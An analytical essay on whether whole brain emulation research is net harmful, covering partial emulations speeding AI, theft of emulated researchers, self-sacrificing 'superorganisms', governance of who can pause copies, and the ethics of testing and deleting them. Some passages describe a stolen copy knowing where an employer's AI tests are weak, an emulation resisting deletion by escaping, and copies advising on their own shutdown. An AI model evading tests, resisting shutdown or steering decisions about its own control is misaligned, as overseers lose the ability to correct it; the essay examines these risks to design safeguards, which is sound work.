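Some people would welcome a finished emulation but think trying to build one is a mistake. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, a 2026 LessWrong post, argues this at length. Its author is almost certainly Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, the advocate of genetic enhancement, because the post links to his notes and a commenter calls its author a co-author of a paper that Benson-Tilsen co-wrote. He thinks a true emulation of a good person would be worth the risk, since that person could make themselves cleverer and might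 then stop AGI from killing everyone, but he objects to what researchers would have to produce on the way.

Researchers will learn to reproduce some of the features that contribute to a brain's intelligence long before the others. They would therefore make partial emulations first, meaning software that has some of these features but doesn't reproduce a whole person. A partial emulation need not speak or think; an accurate long-term simulation of a single neuron would count. Neuroscience advances piece by piece, because small brains are easier to study than large ones and fast electrical signals are easier to model than slow chemical changes. Benson-Tilsen contrasts this with an imaginary project that collects no brain data for the first 95% of its work and then gets all of it at once.

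AI developers could use each piece of an emulation without waiting for the rest, and they don't need the result to be human. If one project emulated a mouse accurately, another could enlarge the simulated mouse's cortex, run it faster and train it with ordinary machine learning. Benson-Tilsen thinks this could make AI much more capable. He therefore expects that solving between 5% and 95% of the emulation problem would be worse than solving none of it, and that most projects that made any progress would stop in that range. At least one company is already looking for such pieces. Benson-Tilsen cites Flourish, which has $500 million in funding and employs a neuroscientist who wants to discover the brain's "core algorithm".

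Secrecy would solve the problem only if a closed project could keep every useful method from leaking until it had finished. Binder's memo estimates that scanning one brain in a year would take 1,000 to 2,000 laboratory workers, so roughly that many people would have to keep quiet. They would also change jobs, and merely knowing that a method works helps rivals reproduce it.

Another idea is to copy a brain without trying to understand it. Benson-Tilsen doubts that this is possible in practice, because every plausible plan saves effort by working out which details matter. Even if it were possible, tools that can copy a whole brain can also copy a small piece of cortex. A project could instead leave out the rules for learning, which he considers the most dangerous part, but he thinks the resulting frozen emulation would be about as useful as a language model.

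Researchers might also use machine learning to fill gaps in their knowledge, by training a network until the emulation as a whole performs well. But a learning rule that works is much easier to find than the one a human brain uses. Benson-Tilsen imagines an emulation that behaves like the original person for 30 seconds and then slowly becomes something else as it learns in an inhuman way. Each gap filled this way makes the emulation more capable but gives people less reason to trust it. Training can easily hide such a substitution, as with the simulated fly that learned to walk with a worm's brain.

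The argument about machine learning is convincing, but the claim that AI developers would benefit much from partial emulations is less certain. Benson-Tilsen accepts that few ideas seem to have passed from neuroscience to AI so far, and says this is because neuroscience has made little progress. One commenter pointed out that AI companies have no trouble improving their models without neuroscience. Benson-Tilsen replied that anyone who expects an emulation to rescue humanity must believe that brains have some ability AI still lacks, and that this ability is what would leak to AI developers.

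His reply doesn't work against people who want emulations because of the values emulations would have. A copy no cleverer than existing AI might still be easier to trust, and it would add little new ability that could leak. His argument is strongest during a long pause in AI development, when brain research could supply the advances the pause was supposed to prevent. But a long pause is also when emulations would be most useful.

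### The case for mapping brains anyway

The main defence of brain mapping in the comments comes from a commenter who is evidently Steven Byrnes, since he refers to Byrnes's essays as his own. He agrees that a project to emulate a person would produce dangerous results along the way, but he thinks mapping connectomes could help alignment more than it helps AI developers.

Byrnes divides the brain into two systems. The cortex runs one large and fairly uniform learning algorithm, which would be dangerous in the wrong hands. The other system, which he calls the Steering Subsystem, contains the innate drives that make people feel lonely or compassionate. To make a human-like AGI kind, its designers may need to know how those drives work. The Steering Subsystem consists of a few thousand small groups of neurons, each doing a different job, and laboratories work out about ten a year. At that rate,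 the work would take centuries. A connectome would help researchers choose which groups to study first, though it would not explain what each one does.

He thinks it would reveal little new about the cortex. Small laboratories have already studied pieces of the cortex in detail, and because similar patterns repeat throughout, mapping the rest would mostly show more of the same. He also doubts that anybody could build a dangerous AI by running a map they didn't understand. He compares this to simulating a computer chip one transistor at a time, which even the fastest modern computer can't do quickly enough to run the 1972 game Pong at normal speed.

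Benson-Tilsen was not persuaded, partly because he gives delaying AGI a higher priority than Byrnes does. He also doubts that funders can tell safe research from dangerous research, and compares them to a used-car buyer who knows there must be a good car on the lot but can't tell which one it is. Many people have justified work that made AI more capable by saying it would help safety even more. He now thinks his own paper, on how an ideal reasoner would handle uncertainty about mathematics, probably should not have been published.

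Byrnes answered that a bad record justifies examining each new proposal carefully, not rejecting them all. That seems right, and his own proposal is specific enough to examine. A project that mapped the regions responsible for innate drives and left out the cortex would keep much of the benefit with less of the risk. But this doesn't justify uploading researchers, because an emulation needs the cortex and its learning rules.

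### What a day is worth

Binder tried to estimate how much emulation research would speed up AI. He listed the main advances in deep learning and judged how much each owed to neuroscience. Over the field's whole history he put the contribution at a generous 20%, over the past 15 years at 5%, and over the past five at almost nothing. He settled on 3% for the future. The world spends perhaps $1 billion to $2 billion a year on the kinds of neuroscience that might matter to AI, so $100 million is about 7% of one year's spending:

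3% × 7% × 365 days ≈ 0.8 days

Binder estimates that AGI would arrive about a day sooner, with a range of 0.2 to 4 days. The upper end allows for a one-in-five chance each decade of a discovery that brings AI forward by five years.

The estimate doesn't refute Benson-Tilsen, because it depends on how much AI has gained from neuroscience in general, and he is worried about a kind of success that neuroscience has never had. A project that discovered how neurons learn would probably matter far more to AI than the average brain study.

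Binder calls a day "essentially negligible", but he thinks the same $100 million would reduce the risk of existential catastrophe by only about three in a million. If having AGI a year later would reduce that risk by 0.14 percentage points, having it 0.8 days sooner would cancel the whole benefit. Many people who worry about AI think an extra year is worth much more than that. So by Binder's own figures, funding emulation before AGI could easily do more harm than good.

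### Stealing a researcher

An emulation is a very large file that somebody could steal. In a 2013 talk, described in Gizmodo's *Would it be evil to build a functional brain inside a computer?*, Anders Sandberg warned of illegal copies of minds and disputes over who owns a brain scan. Shulman expected the temptation to steal emulations to be greater than for any existing software, because businesses spend much more on workers than on programs.

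A stolen copy of a researcher can explain what the researcher's documents leave out, apply that knowledge to new problems and go on making discoveries for the thief. A copied alignment researcher might also know how its employer tests AI systems, where the tests are weak and how to impersonate its colleagues. It would keep this knowledge even if the employer changed its passwords after the theft.

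The copy could refuse to cooperate, but the thief could then restart it from the same saved state and try a different lie, bribe or threat. It would remember none of the earlier attempts. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of working, the chance of success within 300 attempts would be

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%

Honest developers would want to use the same method to test a copy's loyalty. If their records leaked, a thief could see which temptations had worked. The thief could also torture the copy, so the theft could harm the copy as well as its owner.

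For now, an emulation's size offers some protection against theft. Copying 4 petabytes over a connection of 10 gigabits a second would take about 37 days, which gives the owner time to notice. Copying an AI model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, would take less than half an hour. Running the stolen emulation at full speed would also require tens of thousands of chips, which only governments, large companies and anyone able to break into their data centres could use. This protection will weaken as chips and storage get cheaper.

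### Would open research be safer?

Eckersley and Sandberg (2014), in *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, concluded that the danger depends heavily on computer security. The arrival of emulation should be fairly safe if owners can keep control of their computing power, but it is more likely to upset the balance of power between countries if attackers can easily take it. One reason is probably that a country that seized another's chips could use them to run more copies, which could then help it seize still more.

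Eckersley and Sandberg gave a similar answer about openness. If people can secure the computers that run emulations, publishing the methods and software should make emulation safer. If they can't, openness may be more dangerous, because anyone who broke into a large data centre would know how to run emulations on it. Eckersley and Sandberg leaned towards thinking that security was achievable, so they tentatively favoured open research.

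In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Peter Eckersley* (2015), Eckersley said that it was technically feasible to build computers that keep data encrypted throughout, but that nobody did because they were less convenient to work with. Cloud servers often received encrypted data but decrypted it for processing. An emulation on such a server would be exposed the whole time it was running.

Eckersley and Sandberg also thought emulation would be safer if it came sooner, because slower computers would make its effects more gradual. This is consistent with Binder's figures, which imply that 1% of the world's AI chips could run only a few dozen emulations. Eckersley and Sandberg were less sure about a third suggestion, that scientists should scan brains before they fully understand them. There would then be more emulations at the start, which would presumably make it harder for one group to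 dominate the rest.

Benson-Tilsen's argument conflicts with most of this advice. A hurried, open project would publish every partial emulation as soon as it worked, and AI developers would be the best equipped to use them. Eckersley and Sandberg wrote when dangerous AI seemed further away, and they were mainly concerned with the dangers of emulations themselves. If AGI made without copying a brain is the greater danger, there is a good case for publishing methods of securing and testing emulations while keeping discoveries about learning private, though that secrecy would be hard to maintain.

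### Copies that would die for the group

People other than thieves could also misuse a group of copies. In his 2010 paper, Shulman argued that competition would favour "superorganisms", groups of related emulations whose members are willing to sacrifice themselves for the group's aims. Ants and the cells of a body cooperate in a similar way.

Much of their advantage would come from copying and deleting members freely. People work best when they are rested and interested, so a superorganism could save a member in its most productive state and start a fresh copy for each task, which would work for less than an hour and then accept deletion. Shulman thought this might multiply output several times. The group could also teach thousands of copies by different methods, keep the best student as the template for later copies, and delete the others. An emulation that cared mainly about its own survival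 would try to escape rather than accept deletion.

He expected owners to keep making copies until wages fell to the price of the computers that ran the copies. Then even a slightly more productive group could outbid its rivals for hardware, and superorganisms would come to dominate. A country that banned superorganisms might fall behind one that didn't. Superorganisms might also be more willing to fight. Shulman imagines a war in which whoever strikes first destroys the enemy but loses 90% of its own population to the retaliation. This would be a catastrophe for people, but little worse than an ordinary day's deletions for a superorganism, which could replace the dead once it captured enough hardware.

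A government could fill its army and police with copies of one loyal person and regularly replace them with fresh copies, so that their loyalty never changed. Shulman imagined one such officer for every other resident. These officers could defend a liberal constitution or stop people from making weapons of mass destruction, but they could also maintain a totalitarian state for ever.

The same methods could help rival countries trust each other. Each country would contribute copies to joint inspection teams, whose members could go anywhere, watch each other and report treaty violations. Returning the inspectors to a saved state afterwards would erase their memory of any secrets they had seen. Shulman thought such coordination might be necessary because unrestrained competition could force emulations to accept changes that made them more productive but destroyed everything people value about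 being human. He therefore recommended choosing and testing the first emulations very carefully.

The economist Robin Hanson replied in *Shulman On Superorgs* that sharing values takes a lot of effort. Firms and teams do it better than nations, and a single body does it better than a species. As copies learn different jobs, their values may diverge, and finding and correcting the differences would take work. Replacing them all with copies of one template would keep their values the same but lose much of what they had learnt. The template that is best on average may also be worse at each job than a specialist.

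Hanson thought property rights, contracts and trade could provide most of the same benefits. A copy could agree before its creation to start life with certain resources and to end when it could no longer pay for its computer. It would still need legal protection from unrelated emulations that might rob or enslave it, and the same law could protect it from related ones at little extra cost. He accepted that copies of one highly trained worker would find it somewhat easier to cooperate, but saw no reason why this would lead to a single group running the world.

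Hanson has the stronger argument about the economy. Shulman's competition also begins only when emulations are cheap enough to replace human workers, and on present chips they are far too expensive. By Binder's central estimate, giving each of a million people an emulated police officer would take 20 billion chips, more than 400 times as many as the world has. But a government could misuse a few hundred loyal copies in important positions without dominating the economy, and contracts don't protect anyone if the government ignores them.

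### Who chooses the copies, and who can remove them

Anyone who copied a few trusted alignment researchers would be deliberately creating a small superorganism. The copies would share their original's values, and their makers might regularly restart them to keep those values from changing.

In practice, whoever pays for the scanner and the chips would choose the originals, and that would be a government, a very large company or a few donors. They would look for ability but would also be tempted to choose someone loyal to them. The public would have no say unless the law gave it one. An independent panel could choose instead, and could insist on originals who disagree with each other.

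Using different people is a valuable safeguard against abuse. Suppose a project's leaders order something plainly wrong and each of a hundred different researchers has a 5% chance of exposing it. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one does so is

1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 99.4%

Dictators have always depended on large numbers of people, any of whom might refuse, and copying a loyal follower would reduce that dependence. Suppose each of a hundred people has a 5% chance of refusing an order. The chance that at least one refuses is over 99% if they decide independently, but only 5% if they are copies of one person and all make the same decision. The true figures would be closer together, because real colleagues influence each other and copies have different experiences.

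A copy's owner controls its computer and can easily pause or remove it at any time, which gives the owner far more power than an employer has over a human researcher. But the owner might become unwilling to use that power if only the copies understood the safety of the company's AI, or if they were also responsible for the data centre's security. The most dangerous arrangement would be to have the copies advise on whether people should switch them off. A commenter on the net-harm post added that the problem would be much worse if the copies made themselves cleverer, because human societies with very unequal power have seldom treated their weaker members well.

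A sensible arrangement would divide these powers. One body could choose the originals, another could own the chips, and a third could have authority to pause the copies. None of them should employ the copies, and the copies should have no access to the systems that enforce a pause. Outside inspectors, perhaps including copies from a rival organisation as in Shulman's treaty teams, could check that the project was not running more copies than it had declared. These safeguards would slow the research, so a project in a race would be tempted to drop them.

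The copies would also need protection from the people who can pause them, because if a copy is a person, switching it off permanently may be killing someone.

### What makers would owe a copy

Sandberg suggested in his talk that it would be safest to assume an emulation has the same mental processes as the brain it copies. *Ethics of brain emulations* (Sandberg, 2014) proposes a principle of analogy for the treatment of virtual animals. Roughly, if it would be wrong to cause a real mouse a certain pain, we should avoid causing it in an emulated mouse. He suggested giving virtual mice virtual painkillers, which would presumably take few resources and have no effect on a program that couldn't feel anything.

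Bradley and Saad (2025) argue in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* that many ways of making an emulation safe for humans would wrong it. They imagine a company that builds an emulation called Emma from scans of thousands of volunteers. The company tests her in staged situations, erases her memory when she makes bad choices, changes her values, and then sells copies of her to the public. They list ten wrongs this could involve, most of which come directly from ordinary safety precautions.

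| Safety precaution | What it could mean for a copied researcher | Possible wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Staged temptations | Living through escapes and betrayals that never happened | Deception |
| Monitoring its simulated brain | Having no private thoughts | Surveillance |
| Correcting its values | Losing beliefs it held for good reasons | Brainwashing |
| Running it on isolated computers | Being unable to leave | Confinement |
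| Limiting its abilities | Being unable to develop as it chooses | Stunting |
| Deleting it and restarting from a saved copy | Losing months of memories, or dying | Destruction |

The other four are creating Emma for the company's purposes, making her suffer, using her labour without fair pay, and giving her no political voice. Bradley and Saad conclude that developers should delay creating such systems until they have solved these problems. Bradley and Saad don't claim that safe and fair treatment is impossible.

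Some of the wrongs are hard to fix without weakening the precautions. Testing a copy with a fake temptation works best if the copy believes the temptation is real, because a copy that knows it is fake may behave well only for that reason. Keeping a backup makes deletion less final, but it leaves another mind whose future somebody has to decide. The company also can't simply make up for the harm by giving copies pleasure. Bradley and Saad cite the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel's example of someone who punches a colleague after helping her get a large pay rise. The pay rise doesn't make the punch acceptable. Compensating a later copy also does nothing for an earlier one that the company has deleted.

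They extend the argument to people who doubt that emulations are conscious. They think it would be unreasonable to give less than a 1% chance that Emma's interests matter about as much as a human's. At a 1% chance, mistreating a thousand copies does as much expected harm as mistreating ten people.

The story exaggerates how much suffering a real project could cause with present technology. One stage of Emma's training lasts ten million years from her point of view. At $40,000 an hour, that would cost about $3.5 quadrillion, many times the world's annual output. But one copy could suffer all the wrongs in the table in a month.

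Developers could argue that mistreating a few copies is better than letting misaligned AI kill everyone. Bradley and Saad are suspicious of such arguments because people have often used them to justify harming outsiders. They add that if every company mistreats its emulations for fear that a worse company will win, the companies create the race they fear. Their warning is reasonable but not decisive, because societies do ask people to accept serious risks in emergencies, and an alignment researcher might volunteer for this purpose.

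### Consent before the scan

The biggest difference between Emma and a copied researcher is consent. Nobody could have asked Emma before she existed, but a researcher could read the terms before the scan, discuss them with a lawyer and refuse. They could also agree in general to staged tests without knowing which situations would be fake, much as people in medical trials agree that they may receive a placebo.

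This answers only part of Bradley and Saad's case. They point out that consent has to be informed and that a person's mind may change. No volunteer would know what it is like to be an emulation, because nobody has ever been one. We also demand more evidence of real consent for a sacrifice that benefits strangers, such as donating a kidney, than for treatment that benefits the patient. If the developers later alter the copy's values, its continued agreement proves very little.

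Because the copy may be a different person, the safest approach is to require the original's agreement and also the copy's, asking the copy soon after it wakes. Its makers should then have someone who doesn't work for the project ask it regularly whether it still agrees. A frozen emulation would forget each conversation, so it would have to be asked every time it was started.

Consent also means little if the copy can't say no. A copy that resigns still needs a computer to keep running. Running it at human speed for a year would cost about $350 million on Binder's central estimate, so an unconditional right to retirement would make many copies unaffordable. Storing it without running it would cost only about $1 million a year at the memo's price for cloud storage. A project could promise to store every copy that resigned and run it again when computing was cheap enough. That would be much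 better than deletion, though the copy would have to trust somebody to keep the promise.

### Deletion, overwork and failed versions

Restarting copies regularly would end many lives, if each copy counts as a separate person. A hundred copies restarted every three months would mean 400 deletions a year. Shulman notes that some people would consider this no worse than waking up with no memory of a wild night out. The comparison works fairly well for a copy that has existed for a few hours, but not for one that has worked for three months.

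Storing these copies instead would cost about $400 million a year for each year's 400 copies if every copy needed its own complete file. The real cost should be much lower, because copies of the same person have mostly the same synapses and the project would need to save only the differences. The project would therefore have no good economic reason to delete the copies permanently. But stored copies would be another target for thieves, so the owners would have to encrypt them well.

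Overwork is harder to notice, because a copy might never feel overworked. In Bradley and Saad's story, the company finds that Emma does office work best if she thinks she has just had a nap and a pleasant holiday. Every copy starts cheerful, works until she gets tired, then disappears. No copy suffers much, but none ever has a real holiday. A volunteer might agree to this for short tasks, but research takes longer, and a copy that worked for months would need rest, company and interests of its own.

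Running copies quickly would isolate them from the outside world. Sandberg asked whether an emulation has a right to run at the same speed as the outside world so that it can take part in that world. A copy could work at full speed and spend its free time at human speed, but the project would have to pay for chips that did less work during the free time.

The worst treatment might come before any copy could complain. The first attempt to run a human scan will probably contain mistakes, and the resulting copy could be confused, frightened or in pain. Emma spends the equivalent of millions of years in incoherent states before she can think clearly. In the passage Gizmodo quotes, the philosopher Thomas Metzinger compares the first conscious machines to infants engineered to have mental disabilities for research. He argues that these machines would feel the effects of their defects but have nobody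 to represent them on an ethics committee. Sandberg warned that an emulation might have legal rights but be unable to say what it wanted.

A volunteer's consent to the risk would not help here, because the damaged version can't agree to continue. Its makers could reduce the harm by fixing most mistakes in animal versions first, although this would move some of the suffering to animals. They could also run the first human versions for only seconds at a time, watch for activity associated with pain, and stop at the first sign of distress. But Bradley and Saad warn that an early emulation may be in states no human brain has ever been in, so its makers might not recognise its pain.

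### The same risks for imitation models

All four risks apply to imitation models to some degree, but in a different order of importance.

Fine-tuning an existing language model on a researcher's writing would do little to speed up AI, since all the difficult technology already exists. Wyeth's plan to learn an emulation from brain recordings might do more. A commenter on the net-harm post expects the first useful partial emulations to come from methods like this and to imitate a person for a fixed number of seconds. The commenter also thought these emulations might reveal less about how the brain works than a detailed scan would. If so, AI developers would gain fewer ideas from them. Benson-Tilsen asked what an emulated person who lasts 30 seconds could do that a modern AI can't.

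Theft is a bigger danger for imitation models than for emulations, because imitation models have much smaller files and run on much cheaper hardware. According to Binder's figures, a leading AI model needs 8 to 16 chips, which cost $16 to $32 an hour. A thief would gain less than from an emulation, because an imitation captures only what is in the researcher's records. But those records may include years of private messages, and even a shallow imitation could deceive the researcher's colleagues.

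Low running costs also make it easier to use imitation models to concentrate power. A government could run thousands of imitations of one loyal official long before it could run a single emulation. Instances of any AI model already share most of their values and mistakes. Developers also already start instances for a short task and discard them afterwards, as Shulman expected people to do with emulations. Whoever trains an imitation model decides what it is loyal to, so these models need independent control as much as emulations do.

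Mistreatment is the least certain of the four risks. Bradley and Saad extend their argument to advanced AI systems that have some of the features scientists associate with consciousness, such as a central workspace that shares information among the system's parts. They cite a 2020 survey in which about half of philosophers of mind accepted or leaned towards the view that future AI systems could be conscious, and about 22% rejected it or leaned against it. It would be especially hard to find out whether an imitation model was conscious by asking it, because it is trained to reproduce what the original would say. It might describe pain convincingly without feeling any, or report being happy because the original usually was.

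The researcher being copied has interests too. Scanning a researcher's brain requires access to it, but anyone can train a model on their published papers and forum posts without asking them. The researcher could then find copies of themselves working for a company they would never have joined.
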